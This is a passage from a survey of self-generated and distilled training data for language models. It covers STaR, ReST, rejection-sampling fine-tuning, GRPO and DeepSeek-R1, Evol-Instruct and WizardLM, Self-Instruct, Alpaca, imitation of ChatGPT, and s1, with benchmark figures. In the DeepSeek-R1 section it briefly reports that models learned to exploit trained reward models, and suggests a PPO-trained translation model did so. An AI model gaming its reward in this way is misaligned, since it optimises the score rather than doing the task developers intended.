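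Singh and colleagues also compared model-written with human-written solutions. They took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once, and trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each and another on a model solution to each. The copy trained on model solutions did better on the test. Using many solutions per question and several rounds helped further. The researchers think a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

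GPT-J, a weaker model, had seemed to benefit less from its own rationales than from human ones, so the strength of the starting model probably matters. PaLM 2, at least, did not need human-written solutions, though a smaller PaLM 2 model benefited more from the largest model's solutions than from its own.

ReST^EM also improved pass@k for every number of samples that Singh and colleagues tried, usually by the most at $k=1$. When they sampled 64 solutions per MATH question and took the most common answer, the trained model scored 48.82% and the base model 44.02%. With the extra test-time computation that voting requires, the base model thus did better than the trained model did with a single answer (41.9%). Part of what training did was make that ability available in a single attempt.

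### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT, is a simpler relative of these methods that runs the loop only once. Developers sample many solutions, reject the wrong ones and train on the rest. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used RFT in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 solutions per training question. The researchers discarded those with a wrong answer or a calculation error, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the remaining solutions and the human ones together.

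For the baker's problem, this procedure would keep both a solution that adds the 3 rolls before subtracting the 15 and one that follows the order of the story. It would also keep "15 − 3 = 12", since the arithmetic is correct.

LLaMA-7B scored 35.9% on GSM8K when trained on human solutions alone and 41.7% when its own solutions were added. The 33B model did not improve, scoring 54.6% before and 54.5% after. It answered correctly in 89 of 100 attempts, but those attempts contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations per question, compared with more than five for the 7B model. It had overfitted the training questions and repeated the same few solutions.

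When Yuan and colleagues trained the 7B model on solutions pooled from several LLaMA models, it reached 49.3%. Some of the solutions came from larger models, so this is partly distillation. But adding the 33B model's solutions made almost no difference, and a pool without them still improved the 33B model. The variety of the solutions seems to have mattered more than the strength of the models that produced them.

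| Method | Solutions sampled per question | Verifier | Human solutions in the training set? | Starting point of each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, plus one with a hint if it fails | Answer key | No | Base model |
| ReST | 25 to 1,000 | Reward model | Yes | Latest model |
| RFT | 100 | Answer key and calculation check | Yes | Base model (one round only) |
| ReST^EM | 32 or 64 | Answer key or unit tests | No | Base model |

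### From occasional sampling to reinforcement learning

All these methods train for a long time on solutions from an earlier version of the model. The gradient behind STaR is correct only for solutions that the current model would write, and each update makes the old batch match the current model a little less well. Using smaller batches and sampling more often reduces this mismatch. If a model writes a few solutions, takes one training step on them, discards them and writes new ones, the loop becomes on-policy reinforcement learning. When an answer key or a program supplies the reward, people call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

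Most such methods also learn from failures. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of solutions to each question and gives solution $i$ the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the size of the group. Training makes solutions with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. The baker's four solutions have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, so their weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1. STaR's filter would give 1, 0, 0 and 1. If all four were right or all four wrong, there would be no difference to learn from, and the question would drop out of that step.

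*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 solutions per question. DeepSeek generated the solutions in batches of 8,192 and spread each batch over 16 steps, so the model wrote about 650 fresh batches, compared with three in ReST^EM. GRPO limits the effect of the remaining mismatch between the current model and the version that wrote the batch. It compares each token's probability under the two and caps how much the ratio can count.

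The reward came from fixed rules. One part checked the final answer, or ran test cases for code, and the other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, as the model trained with PPO seems to have done in the translation experiments.

On the AIME 2024 math competition, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% with majority voting. Its solutions became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives without having been shown examples of this. Its text was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

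To fix that, DeepSeek built its main model, R1, in several stages. It began with a few thousand examples in a readable style, applied reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling to build a new fine-tuning set, and finished with more reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a more recent model whose training included a similar middle stage. Its developers sampled four solutions per question from a model that had been through reinforcement learning, filtered them down to about a million examples, and retrained from the clean pretrained model. Rejection sampling is thus still used to transfer what one model learned through reinforcement learning to a fresh model.

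### The offline loop in 2025 and 2026

Simple filtering can come close to GRPO if sampling is frequent. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested RAFT, which repeats rejection sampling on a new set of problems at every iteration and trains only on correct solutions. RAFT raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. A version with GRPO's correction for outdated samples reached 56.1%, compared with 56.3% for GRPO.

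The corrected version of RAFT learned faster than GRPO for about the first hundred iterations and then slowed down. Its outputs had become less varied, so it found fewer new ways to solve problems. Training on failures seems to have helped GRPO avoid this.

The gap is larger when new solutions are sampled rarely. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same puzzles about filtering and counting numbers, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Fine-tuning on a single batch of 192 solutions per puzzle produced scores between 65.9% and 69.6%, no real improvement on the base model's 67.3%, while GRPO scored between 74.3% and 78.8%. On one set of puzzles, three rounds of fine-tuning with fresh samples closed about 30% of an 11-point gap.

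Chaudhry tuned the fine-tuning runs carefully and GRPO not at all, so poor settings are unlikely to explain why fine-tuning did worse. But the fine-tuning method had a known weakness in that it kept every correct solution, with no cap per problem. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the mixed-difficulty set were for hard puzzles, where GRPO had most of its advantage. A cap like the one in ReST^EM might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also covers only one artificial task, with at most 100 training puzzles. With 64 attempts per puzzle, the base model solved as many puzzles as the GRPO models did, a pattern that has led to a dispute over whether such training adds new abilities.

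*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the plain offline loop can still improve a small model. The method samples ten solutions per question, removes the wrong ones, and fine-tunes the latest model on one correct solution for each of 2,000 questions. Each round replaces the previous round's data, so any later gains can't come from a larger dataset. Google's Gemma-2-2B went from 41.9% to 52.5% on GSM8K in the first round and reached 57.6% after the fourth. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters went from 78.6% to 91.5% in one round.

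Most of the benefit came early. Gemma's pass@20 rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and then stayed almost flat, so the later rounds mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Some of the first-round gain may have come from learning the answer format, which the test required exactly. Even training on unfiltered solutions added about 3 points, though it lowered pass@20.

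Costello and colleagues also varied who wrote the 2,000 solutions. Gemma-2-2B scored 45.5% when trained on human solutions, 52.5% when trained on its own, and 54.0% when trained on those of the larger Gemma-2-9B. Switching from human to model-written solutions raised the score far more than switching to a stronger model did.

The offline loop can also prepare data for online training. In *ReST-RL* (2025), Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang first sample a batch of programs for each coding problem and drop the problems on which all programs get similar rewards. They then use the opening lines of a problem's best program as an extra starting point for GRPO. The model writes the rest itself, so it practises from a promising position without copying the stored ending. For the baker's problem, this would mean starting some attempts from "4 × 6 = 24".

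After two rounds with Qwen3-8B, this combined method averaged 65.5% on six coding benchmarks, up from 50.3%. Ordinary GRPO reached 59.0%, and an offline method that sampled solutions and trained on them with DPO reached 52.6%. On three older coding models, the combined method's advantage over GRPO was smaller, at about 2 to 4 points. On Llama-3-8B, it used 1,752 GPU-hours, including the initial sampling, while GRPO used 2,080 for the same number of steps.

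These experiments suggest that online training is better when developers have the resources for it, mostly because it keeps drawing samples from the current model and also learns from the failed ones. The purely offline loop is simpler, but its results depend heavily on how often it generates new samples and how evenly those samples cover the problems.

### What people and other models supplied

ReST had the most outside help of the original methods. It first trained its models on human translations and kept them in the data for the Improve steps. The reward model was a separate network called Metric X, trained on human ratings. It was an external teacher in the sense that it scored translations, though it wrote none, and its mistakes limited how many Grow steps were worth running.

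ReST^EM used no other model. People supplied the MATH problems and their answers, the APPS problems and their unit tests, and a few worked examples for the prompt. Singh and colleagues list the need for such a problem set and a reward function as the method's main limitations. The set can be fairly small, since 1,000 MATH questions were enough for a significant gain, but each new subject needs its own set.

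Costello and colleagues describe their loop as self-improvement "without external supervision", but it uses GSM8K's answer key to choose which solutions to keep. Zhoubian and colleagues reward each program according to the share of test cases it passes. R1-Zero also relied on questions with known answers or tests, and on what DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned in pretraining. In the *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* pipeline, a language model helps filter the data by judging whether the reasoning is coherent, so the choice of training data depends partly on a model's judgment.

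## How does WizardLM make instructions harder, and what does ChatGPT supply?

STaR and ReST generate new solutions to existing questions, while WizardLM also has ChatGPT write new instructions. An instruction is anything a user might ask a model to do, from adding two numbers to drafting an email. WizardLM's seed data came from Alpaca, a project that took its method and human-written examples from Self-Instruct.

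### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They and their labmates first wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example. At each step, the procedure shows GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier, and GPT-3 writes new ones. For each new instruction, it then writes an input, if the task needs one, and an output. Fixed rules discard instructions that overlap too much with existing ones or mention things like images, which GPT-3 couldn't process. The procedure adds the remaining tasks to the pool it draws on in later steps.

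The procedure produced about 52,000 instructions. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a 100-point measure of overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8.

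A dataset with so many wrong outputs probably didn't teach GPT-3 many new facts. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text when given an instruction, and didn't stop when it should have. Much of the gain must have come from learning to respond to instructions at all.

Wang and colleagues also tested what a stronger model would add. They kept the instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003, a later version of InstructGPT, write new outputs. GPT-3 did 10% better in human evaluation when trained on these outputs than on its own.

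In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) reused the 175 tasks and most of the procedure, but had text-davinci-003 write both the instructions and the outputs. They then trained a different model, Meta's LLaMA 7B, on the resulting 52,000 examples. This turned self-distillation into distillation from an external teacher. The data cost under $500 and the training under $100.

In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answer won 90 times and text-davinci-003's won 89 times, but the judges were the five student authors. Alpaca had learned from its teacher to give short answers. It also made things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

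### How Evol-Instruct rewrites an instruction

Self-Instruct gives developers little control over how difficult the new instructions are. Evol-Instruct, the method behind WizardLM, was designed to give them more control. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced the method, and the conference version (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) added more experiments.

In each round, the procedure picks one of six operations at random for every instruction and sends ChatGPT the matching prompt. Five of the operations are "in-depth", meaning that they make the instruction harder:

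- **Add constraints:** add one more requirement.
- **Deepening:** ask about the subject in more depth.
- **Concretizing:** replace general concepts with specific ones.
- **Increase reasoning steps:** make the task require more steps.
- **Complicate input:** add material such as a table, a formula or code.

In the sixth operation, "in-breadth", ChatGPT writes a completely new instruction in the same domain, about as long and as difficult as the old one but on a rarer subject. This keeps the dataset from becoming a set of harder variations on the same topics.

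In the in-depth prompts, Xu and colleagues ask ChatGPT for a version of each instruction that is "a bit harder" for systems like ChatGPT and GPT-4, but that people can still understand and answer. They let ChatGPT add no more than 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the trained model generalise worse.

Three rounds might change the baker's problem like this. The rewrites and answers are invented.

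| Round | Operation | Instruction | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | – | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. She sells 15 rolls and then bakes 3 more. How many rolls does she have? | 12 |
| 1 | Add constraints | A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each. **She throws away one burnt roll from each tray before opening.** She sells 15 rolls and then bakes 3 more. How many rolls does she have? | 8 |
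| 2 | Increase reasoning steps | As in round 1, but the question becomes: **She packs the remaining rolls in bags of 3. How many full bags does she fill, and how many rolls are left over?** | 2 bags, 2 left over |
| 3 | Complicate input | As in round 2, but "She sells 15 rolls" becomes: **Her hourly sales are in the Python list [6, 4, 5].** | 2 bags, 2 left over |

After each rewrite, ChatGPT answers the new instruction. The procedure then discards the rewrite if any of these four things is true:

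1. ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing to the previous version.
2. The answer contains "sorry" and is under 80 words long, which suggests that ChatGPT couldn't answer.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and very common words such as "the".
4. The instruction contains leftovers from the rewriting prompt, such as the words "given prompt".

Successful rewrites go on to the next round. When a rewrite fails, the old instruction goes back into the pool for another attempt.

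None of these rules checks whether the answer is correct. The seed problem had a known answer of 12, but that answer no longer applied after the first rewrite. If ChatGPT forgot the burnt rolls and answered 12 in round 1, the example would still pass all four rules. In STaR, the answer key would catch that mistake. Evol-Instruct has no answer key for the rewritten problems, so a model trained with it learns ChatGPT's answers whether or not they are correct.

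The rewrites can also be bad questions. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a tree of instructions that grows from "1+1=?" and includes a question about how to prove 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture". That conjecture is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes, so the question makes little sense as worded.

### What ChatGPT supplied

Xu and colleagues started with Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and ran four rounds of rewriting. Each instruction took three ChatGPT calls per round, or 52,000 × 4 × 3 = 624,000 calls in total. They ended up with 250,000 instructions. Four rounds can produce at most 208,000 rewrites, so the 250,000 must include the original instructions. The four rules therefore seem to have removed only about 10,000 rewrites, or 5%.

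The researchers then trained on a random sample of 70,000 examples to match Vicuna, a rival model trained on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The student model was LLaMA 7B in the 2023 version of the paper and LLaMA 13B in the 2024 version.

ChatGPT wrote the new instructions, answered them and did the only part of the filtering that required judgement. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated the seed instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-4 helped evaluate WizardLM. People wrote the 175 original tasks and the rewriting prompts. They contributed much more indirectly, because OpenAI had hired many annotators to write the instructions and answers used to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor.

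### How good was the first WizardLM?

In these 2023 results, "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5. Human raters compared answers from the 7B WizardLM model and ChatGPT on a test set built by the WizardLM team. WizardLM won 28.0% of the comparisons and ChatGPT won 40.8%, with the rest tied. On the hardest instructions, WizardLM won 42.9% and ChatGPT won 35.0%, but GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answers to the same instructions. By GPT-4's scores, WizardLM averaged 78% of ChatGPT's level across the skills tested and was weak in code, mathematics and reasoning.

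WizardLM's win over ChatGPT on hard instructions is weak evidence. Even if all 218 test instructions had counted as hard, its 7.9-point lead would have a standard error of about 6 points, assuming one verdict per instruction. Only some were hard, so the uncertainty was probably larger. The main text of the 2024 version no longer includes the claim that WizardLM beat ChatGPT on these instructions.

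The 2024 results show that the 78% figure is even less informative. In these, GPT-4 scored 13B models on the same kind of test, with ChatGPT's score set to 100.

| Model | GPT-4's score | GSM8K | HumanEval | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 13B, with answers from ChatGPT | 76.6 | 8.4% | 9.2% | 43.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 86.9 | 24.3% | 12.5% | 54.6 |
| WizardLM 13B | 89.1 | 37.2% | 24.0% | 59.0 |
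| ChatGPT | 100 | 80.8% | 48.1% | 76.2 |

When GPT-4 graded their answers, Alpaca scored more than three-quarters as high as ChatGPT, but it solved only about a tenth as many GSM8K problems. A judge that scores answers to everyday requests evidently gives a lot of credit for fluent, relevant text. All three smaller models were trained on ChatGPT's text, so they could easily have learned its style without its ability. Critics of such imitation soon investigated this problem in detail.

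Tests scored with answer keys or unit tests are better evidence, and they also favor WizardLM over Alpaca. Both models started from LLaMA 13B and trained on 70,000 examples with answers from ChatGPT. The main difference was the instructions, and Evol-Instruct raised the nine-test average by 15.5 points, so harder instructions improved more than the model's style.

### WizardCoder, WizardMath and Auto Evol-Instruct

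*WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023), from the same research group, adapted Evol-Instruct to programming. It used GPT-3.5 to rewrite and answer about 20,000 programming instructions from the Code Alpaca dataset. Some of the rewriting operations suit only code, such as demanding a faster program or including faulty code to mislead the model. After each round, the researchers tested the model on a separate set of problems and stopped if its score dropped. This outside check, which WizardLM lacked, applied to whole rounds and not to individual answers.

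WizardCoder solved 57.3% of HumanEval after being trained from StarCoder, an open 15-billion-parameter model that solved 33.6% by itself. Later rounds of rewriting make both the instructions and the answers longer, so Luo and colleagues checked whether the model was just benefiting from more text. With 2.3 million tokens of training data, the original instructions gave 44.5% and the first round of rewrites gave 51.8%. With about 20,000 examples each, the original instructions gave 45.7%, the first round 56.1% and the fourth round 51.2%. Most of the benefit came from the first rewrite, and the hardest instructions were not the best when used alone.

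*WizardMath* (2023) relied on a stronger teacher for nearly everything. GPT-4 rewrote the training questions of GSM8K and MATH over five rounds, two of which made them easier and three harder. Removing duplicates and questions too similar to the test sets left 418,000 questions, and GPT-4 answered them all.

They then trained two reward models. One scores how difficult and clearly stated a question is, and learned from GPT-4's rankings. The other scores each step of a solution, and learned from GPT-4's verdicts on steps that a fine-tuned Llama 2 model had written. The reward for a solution during reinforcement learning was

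$$r = r^q\cdot\min_i r_i,$$

where $r^q$ is the score of the question and $r_i$ is the score of step $i$. Taking the minimum means that a single bad step ruins the whole solution. This is a defence against false positives. "15 − 3 = 12" would get a low reward, provided GPT-4 had taught the reward model that correct arithmetic can still be an irrelevant step.

In a later version of the paper, WizardMath raised Mistral 7B from 42.9% to 90.7% on GSM8K and from 12.9% to 55.4% on MATH, where the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 52.6%. The student beat an early model from its teacher's family, but on a narrow subject and after training on hundreds of thousands of questions derived from the two benchmarks' own training sets. GPT-4 also evolved the questions, answered them and did the scoring, so we can't tell from this result how much each of those jobs contributed.

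Evol-Instruct needs people to write new rewriting prompts for each subject. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) automated this work in *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models*. In their method, Auto Evol-Instruct, the evolving model starts with a general prompt and follows it to list ways of making an instruction harder, plan a rewrite, carry it out and check it. GPT-4 then reviews a small batch of rewrites, describes what went wrong and proposes several improved prompts. The method tests each prompt on 50 instructions and keeps the one with the fewest failed rewrites. After about ten such steps, the evolving model uses the final prompt to rewrite the whole dataset, then answers the new instructions.

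The failures that GPT-4 found with the starting prompt show how easily rewriting breaks a mathematics problem:

- A restaurant problem gave two different prices for the same chicken.
- A problem about a discount on shoes included its own answer.
- A problem about eating crackers required the eater to stand on one foot, blindfolded, reciting the alphabet backwards.

The last one is longer than the original but no harder to calculate. Zeng and colleagues' automatic test for failed rewrites would miss most such flaws because it checks only how the answer is phrased. For example, it counts a rewrite as failed if the answer begins with "Thank you" and ends with a question mark, which suggests the rewrite gave the model no task to do.

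| Method | Seed data | Who writes or evolves instructions? | Who answers? | Who filters or scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 human tasks | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | Fixed rules |
| Alpaca | The same 175 tasks | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | Fixed rules |
| WizardLM | Alpaca's 52,000 instructions | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and fixed rules |
| WizardCoder | Code Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Test problems, after each round |
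| WizardMath | GSM8K and MATH | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements |
| Auto Evol-Instruct | Chat, mathematics or code datasets | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | The evolving model | Fixed rules, with GPT-4 improving the prompt |

### Replacing ChatGPT with another model

Evol-Instruct keeps most of its benefit when a weaker model replaces ChatGPT, which suggests that it doesn't work mainly because ChatGPT is a good teacher. When Xu and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model, WizardLM's nine-test average fell from 59.0 to 56.3. Alpaca averaged 43.4, so WizardLM kept about 83% of its improvement over Alpaca.

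Other changes mattered as much or more. Starting from real users' instructions instead of Alpaca's raised the average to 61.9, although the GSM8K score fell, probably because those instructions included less mathematics. Switching the student from LLaMA 13B to the newer Mistral 7B raised the average to 65.8, a gain more than twice as large as the difference between the two evolvers.

Xu and colleagues reasonably conclude that Evol-Instruct does not depend on ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that the method works without a teacher. Llama-2-70B-Chat has more than five times as many parameters as the student, and Meta had already trained it to follow instructions. The seeds still came from text-davinci-003.

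Luo and colleagues made similar replacements for WizardCoder. The table gives HumanEval scores.

| Evolving model | StarCoder 15B as student | CodeLlama 34B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59.8% | 73.2% |
| CodeLlama-Instruct 34B | 55.5% | 70.1% |

GPT-4 was much better at programming than GPT-3.5, scoring 88.4% on HumanEval compared with 73.2%, but using it as the evolver made little difference, especially for the stronger student. The bottom right result is the most interesting because the evolver and student are both versions of CodeLlama. The student scored 53.7% before this training, and the evolver scored only 41.5%, though by a slightly different testing procedure. Luo and colleagues' table identifies the runs only by the evolving model, so it doesn't show which model wrote the answers. If CodeLlama wrote them, a model family improved a lot with very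 little outside help, but if GPT-3.5 wrote them, as it did in the main experiment, most of the teaching came from outside.

In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model helped more with some prompts than with others. They trained Mistral 7B on about 7,000 rewritten GSM8K questions. Training on the original questions gave a score of 56.9%. With the human-written Evol-Instruct prompts, rewriting the questions with GPT-3.5 raised the score to 61.4% and with GPT-4 to 63.2%, a difference of 1.8 points. With the optimized prompts, the scores were 64.4% and 70.7%, a difference of 6.3 points. GPT-3.5 with the optimized prompts did slightly better than GPT-4 with the human-written ones, though GPT-4 had helped to write the optimized prompts. The model that rewrote the questions also wrote the answers, so some of GPT-4's advantage may come from more accurate solutions.

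Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, tested the rewriting of instructions separately from the answering. They had either Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-70B rewrite the instructions, and used Qwen-2.5-72B to answer both sets. They then trained six small models on each dataset and compared them on eight scores for following instructions, mathematics and code. The instructions rewritten by the 8B model led to the higher score in 42 of the 48 comparisons. Some of the differences are tiny, and the comparisons are not independent because four of the eight scores come from one benchmark. But the overall result was similar when Qwen models with 7 and 72 billion parameters rewrote the instructions. These results don't show that a stronger model writes more useful instructions.

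Hui and colleagues think the larger model follows the rewriting prompt too predictably. It gave higher probabilities to its most likely tokens, so its rewrites were less varied, while the smaller model produced a wider range of harder instructions. The difficulty of the smaller model's instructions became a problem in the third round, when Qwen-2.5-72B rated nearly 70% of its rewrites of general instructions as "very hard" and student models trained on that round's data got worse at following instructions and writing code.

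Selecting from the third-round data helped. Hui and colleagues scored each pair of an instruction $Q$ and an answer $A$ by

$$\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(Q)\,L(A)},$$

where $L$ is a model's average loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text. The ratio of $L(A\mid Q)$ to $L(A)$ is high when the instruction does little to help the model predict the answer, which suggests that the model still has something to learn. Dividing by $L(Q)$ lowers the score of instructions that are themselves strange or hard to predict. Training on the top-scoring quarter of the data gave slightly better results on instruction following than training on all of it.

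Together, these experiments suggest that a fairly weak model can make instructions harder, but they provide less evidence about whether a weak model can answer them. Hui and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to write the answers throughout, and in Self-Instruct, replacing only the answers clearly improved the results. A rewritten instruction only needs to be reasonable and somewhat harder than the original, but an answer has to be right, and Evol-Instruct has no way to check that. Whether the strongest available model gives the best answers to learn from is a separate question.

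### Small models as their own instruction writers

By 2025, researchers were also trying to generate instructions without a large commercial model. *REFINE-AF* (2025) starts with the same 175 tasks as Self-Instruct, but uses Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to generate the new data. It then adds reinforcement learning from automated feedback to the usual fine-tuning. WizardMath also combines instruction writing with reinforcement learning.

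Without a commercial teacher, REFINE-AF took about 20 days to generate 15,000 instructions, while Taori and colleagues had bought 52,000 instructions with answers from text-davinci-003 for less than $500. REFINE-AF also needs the 175 human tasks to get started. Some self-play methods try to avoid needing such tasks by having the model invent its own problems.

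## What does a model gain from training on a stronger model's outputs?

The first WizardLM models were much closer to ChatGPT in style than in mathematics scores. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied this gap in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and concluded that imitation mostly passes on a teacher's style. Less than two years later, small models trained instead on long worked solutions were beating GPT-4o at competition mathematics.

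### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA 7B and 13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of public ChatGPT answers. These came from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers in a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges on chat servers. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

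On tests with known answers, by contrast, accuracy stayed flat or fell however much ChatGPT text the models trained on. These tests covered exam questions, programming and factual recall. The table gives scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. For comparison, ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No ChatGPT text | 17 | 20 |
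| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Gudibande and colleagues made the targeted data by taking ten real questions with answers, showing ChatGPT five at a time and asking for similar ones. Training on only 6,000 of these generated examples cut the 13B model's gap to ChatGPT from 11 points to 4.

The models picked up ChatGPT's style quickly. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone before training and 99% after training on 20 million tokens. After 150 million tokens, the model wrote a list in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, close to the 83% for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. One test prompt asked how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on an older one. The imitation model's answer had an overview, a list and a closing summary, as ChatGPT's did, but its content was completely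 wrong. A crowdworker who doesn't know the subject can easily miss such errors, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowdworkers'.

Style probably comes first because every training example shows the teacher's tone and layout, while a particular fact may appear in one example or none. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which uses perhaps a thousand times more text than fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already knows. They also warn that training on facts the student doesn't know may teach it to guess. In their experiments, using a larger base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT text.

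I̶t is a good argument about facts, but the experiments have limits.

Natural Questions is scored by exact match with the reference answer, which penalizes a model that has learned to reply in paragraphs and favors one trained on answers a few words long. The fall from 17 to 10 therefore probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost, and the rise to 22 may partly reflect a better answer format. Gudibande and colleagues also note that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in pretraining, and that they tried only simple ways of collecting data.

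The content of the data matters too. Everyday conversations contain few hard problems. WizardLM trained LLaMA 13B on harder instructions, again with ChatGPT's answers, and the resulting model scored more than four times as high as Alpaca on GSM8K. Teachers have also improved, and Lambert judges that model-written data became reliable enough for this kind of training only with GPT-4-class models.

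### Distilling long reasoning

A student model that knows how to proceed can work out the answers to many mathematics problems, but it can't work out a fact it has never read, such as the capital of Tanzania. Reasoning models write out the process of solving a problem at length. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4o's whole answers averaged 711. The longer text includes false starts, checks and changes of approach, which a short answer leaves out.

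*DeepSeek-R1* describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples made with R1, without using reinforcement learning on these student models. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The 7B student scored 55.5% and the 32B student 72.6%, not far below R1's 79.8%.

However, the smallest student scored lower than GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions (33.8% to 49.9%). This fits the 2023 argument fairly well, since science questions require more factual knowledge than competition mathematics does.

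DeepSeek also tested whether a 32B model could do as well without a teacher. It ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science questions.

| Training of the 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

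Distillation scored higher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME. Training the student this way also took much less compute, but only because R1 already existed. The comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek used for reinforcement learning on that far larger model. DeepSeek concludes that progress beyond existing abilities may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

The distilled models may also be able to solve problems that their base models can't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared pass@k for four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, one trained with reinforcement learning and one distilled from R1. The distilled version stayed well above the base model as the number of attempts grew, while the base model's ability limited the version trained with reinforcement learning.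 The comparison included only one distilled model, but it suggests that R1's text added something that the base model rarely or never produced.

### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student on only 1,000 examples of a teacher's reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They dropped questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

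The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with budget forcing. In budget forcing, the software blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait" instead. The model then continues and sometimes corrects itself. Gemini scored 60.0% on the same test.

Careful selection seems to have made most of the data unnecessary. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, and training on 1,000 random ones gave 36.7%. But AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the full dataset's advantage over the selected examples runs from −13 to +20 points.

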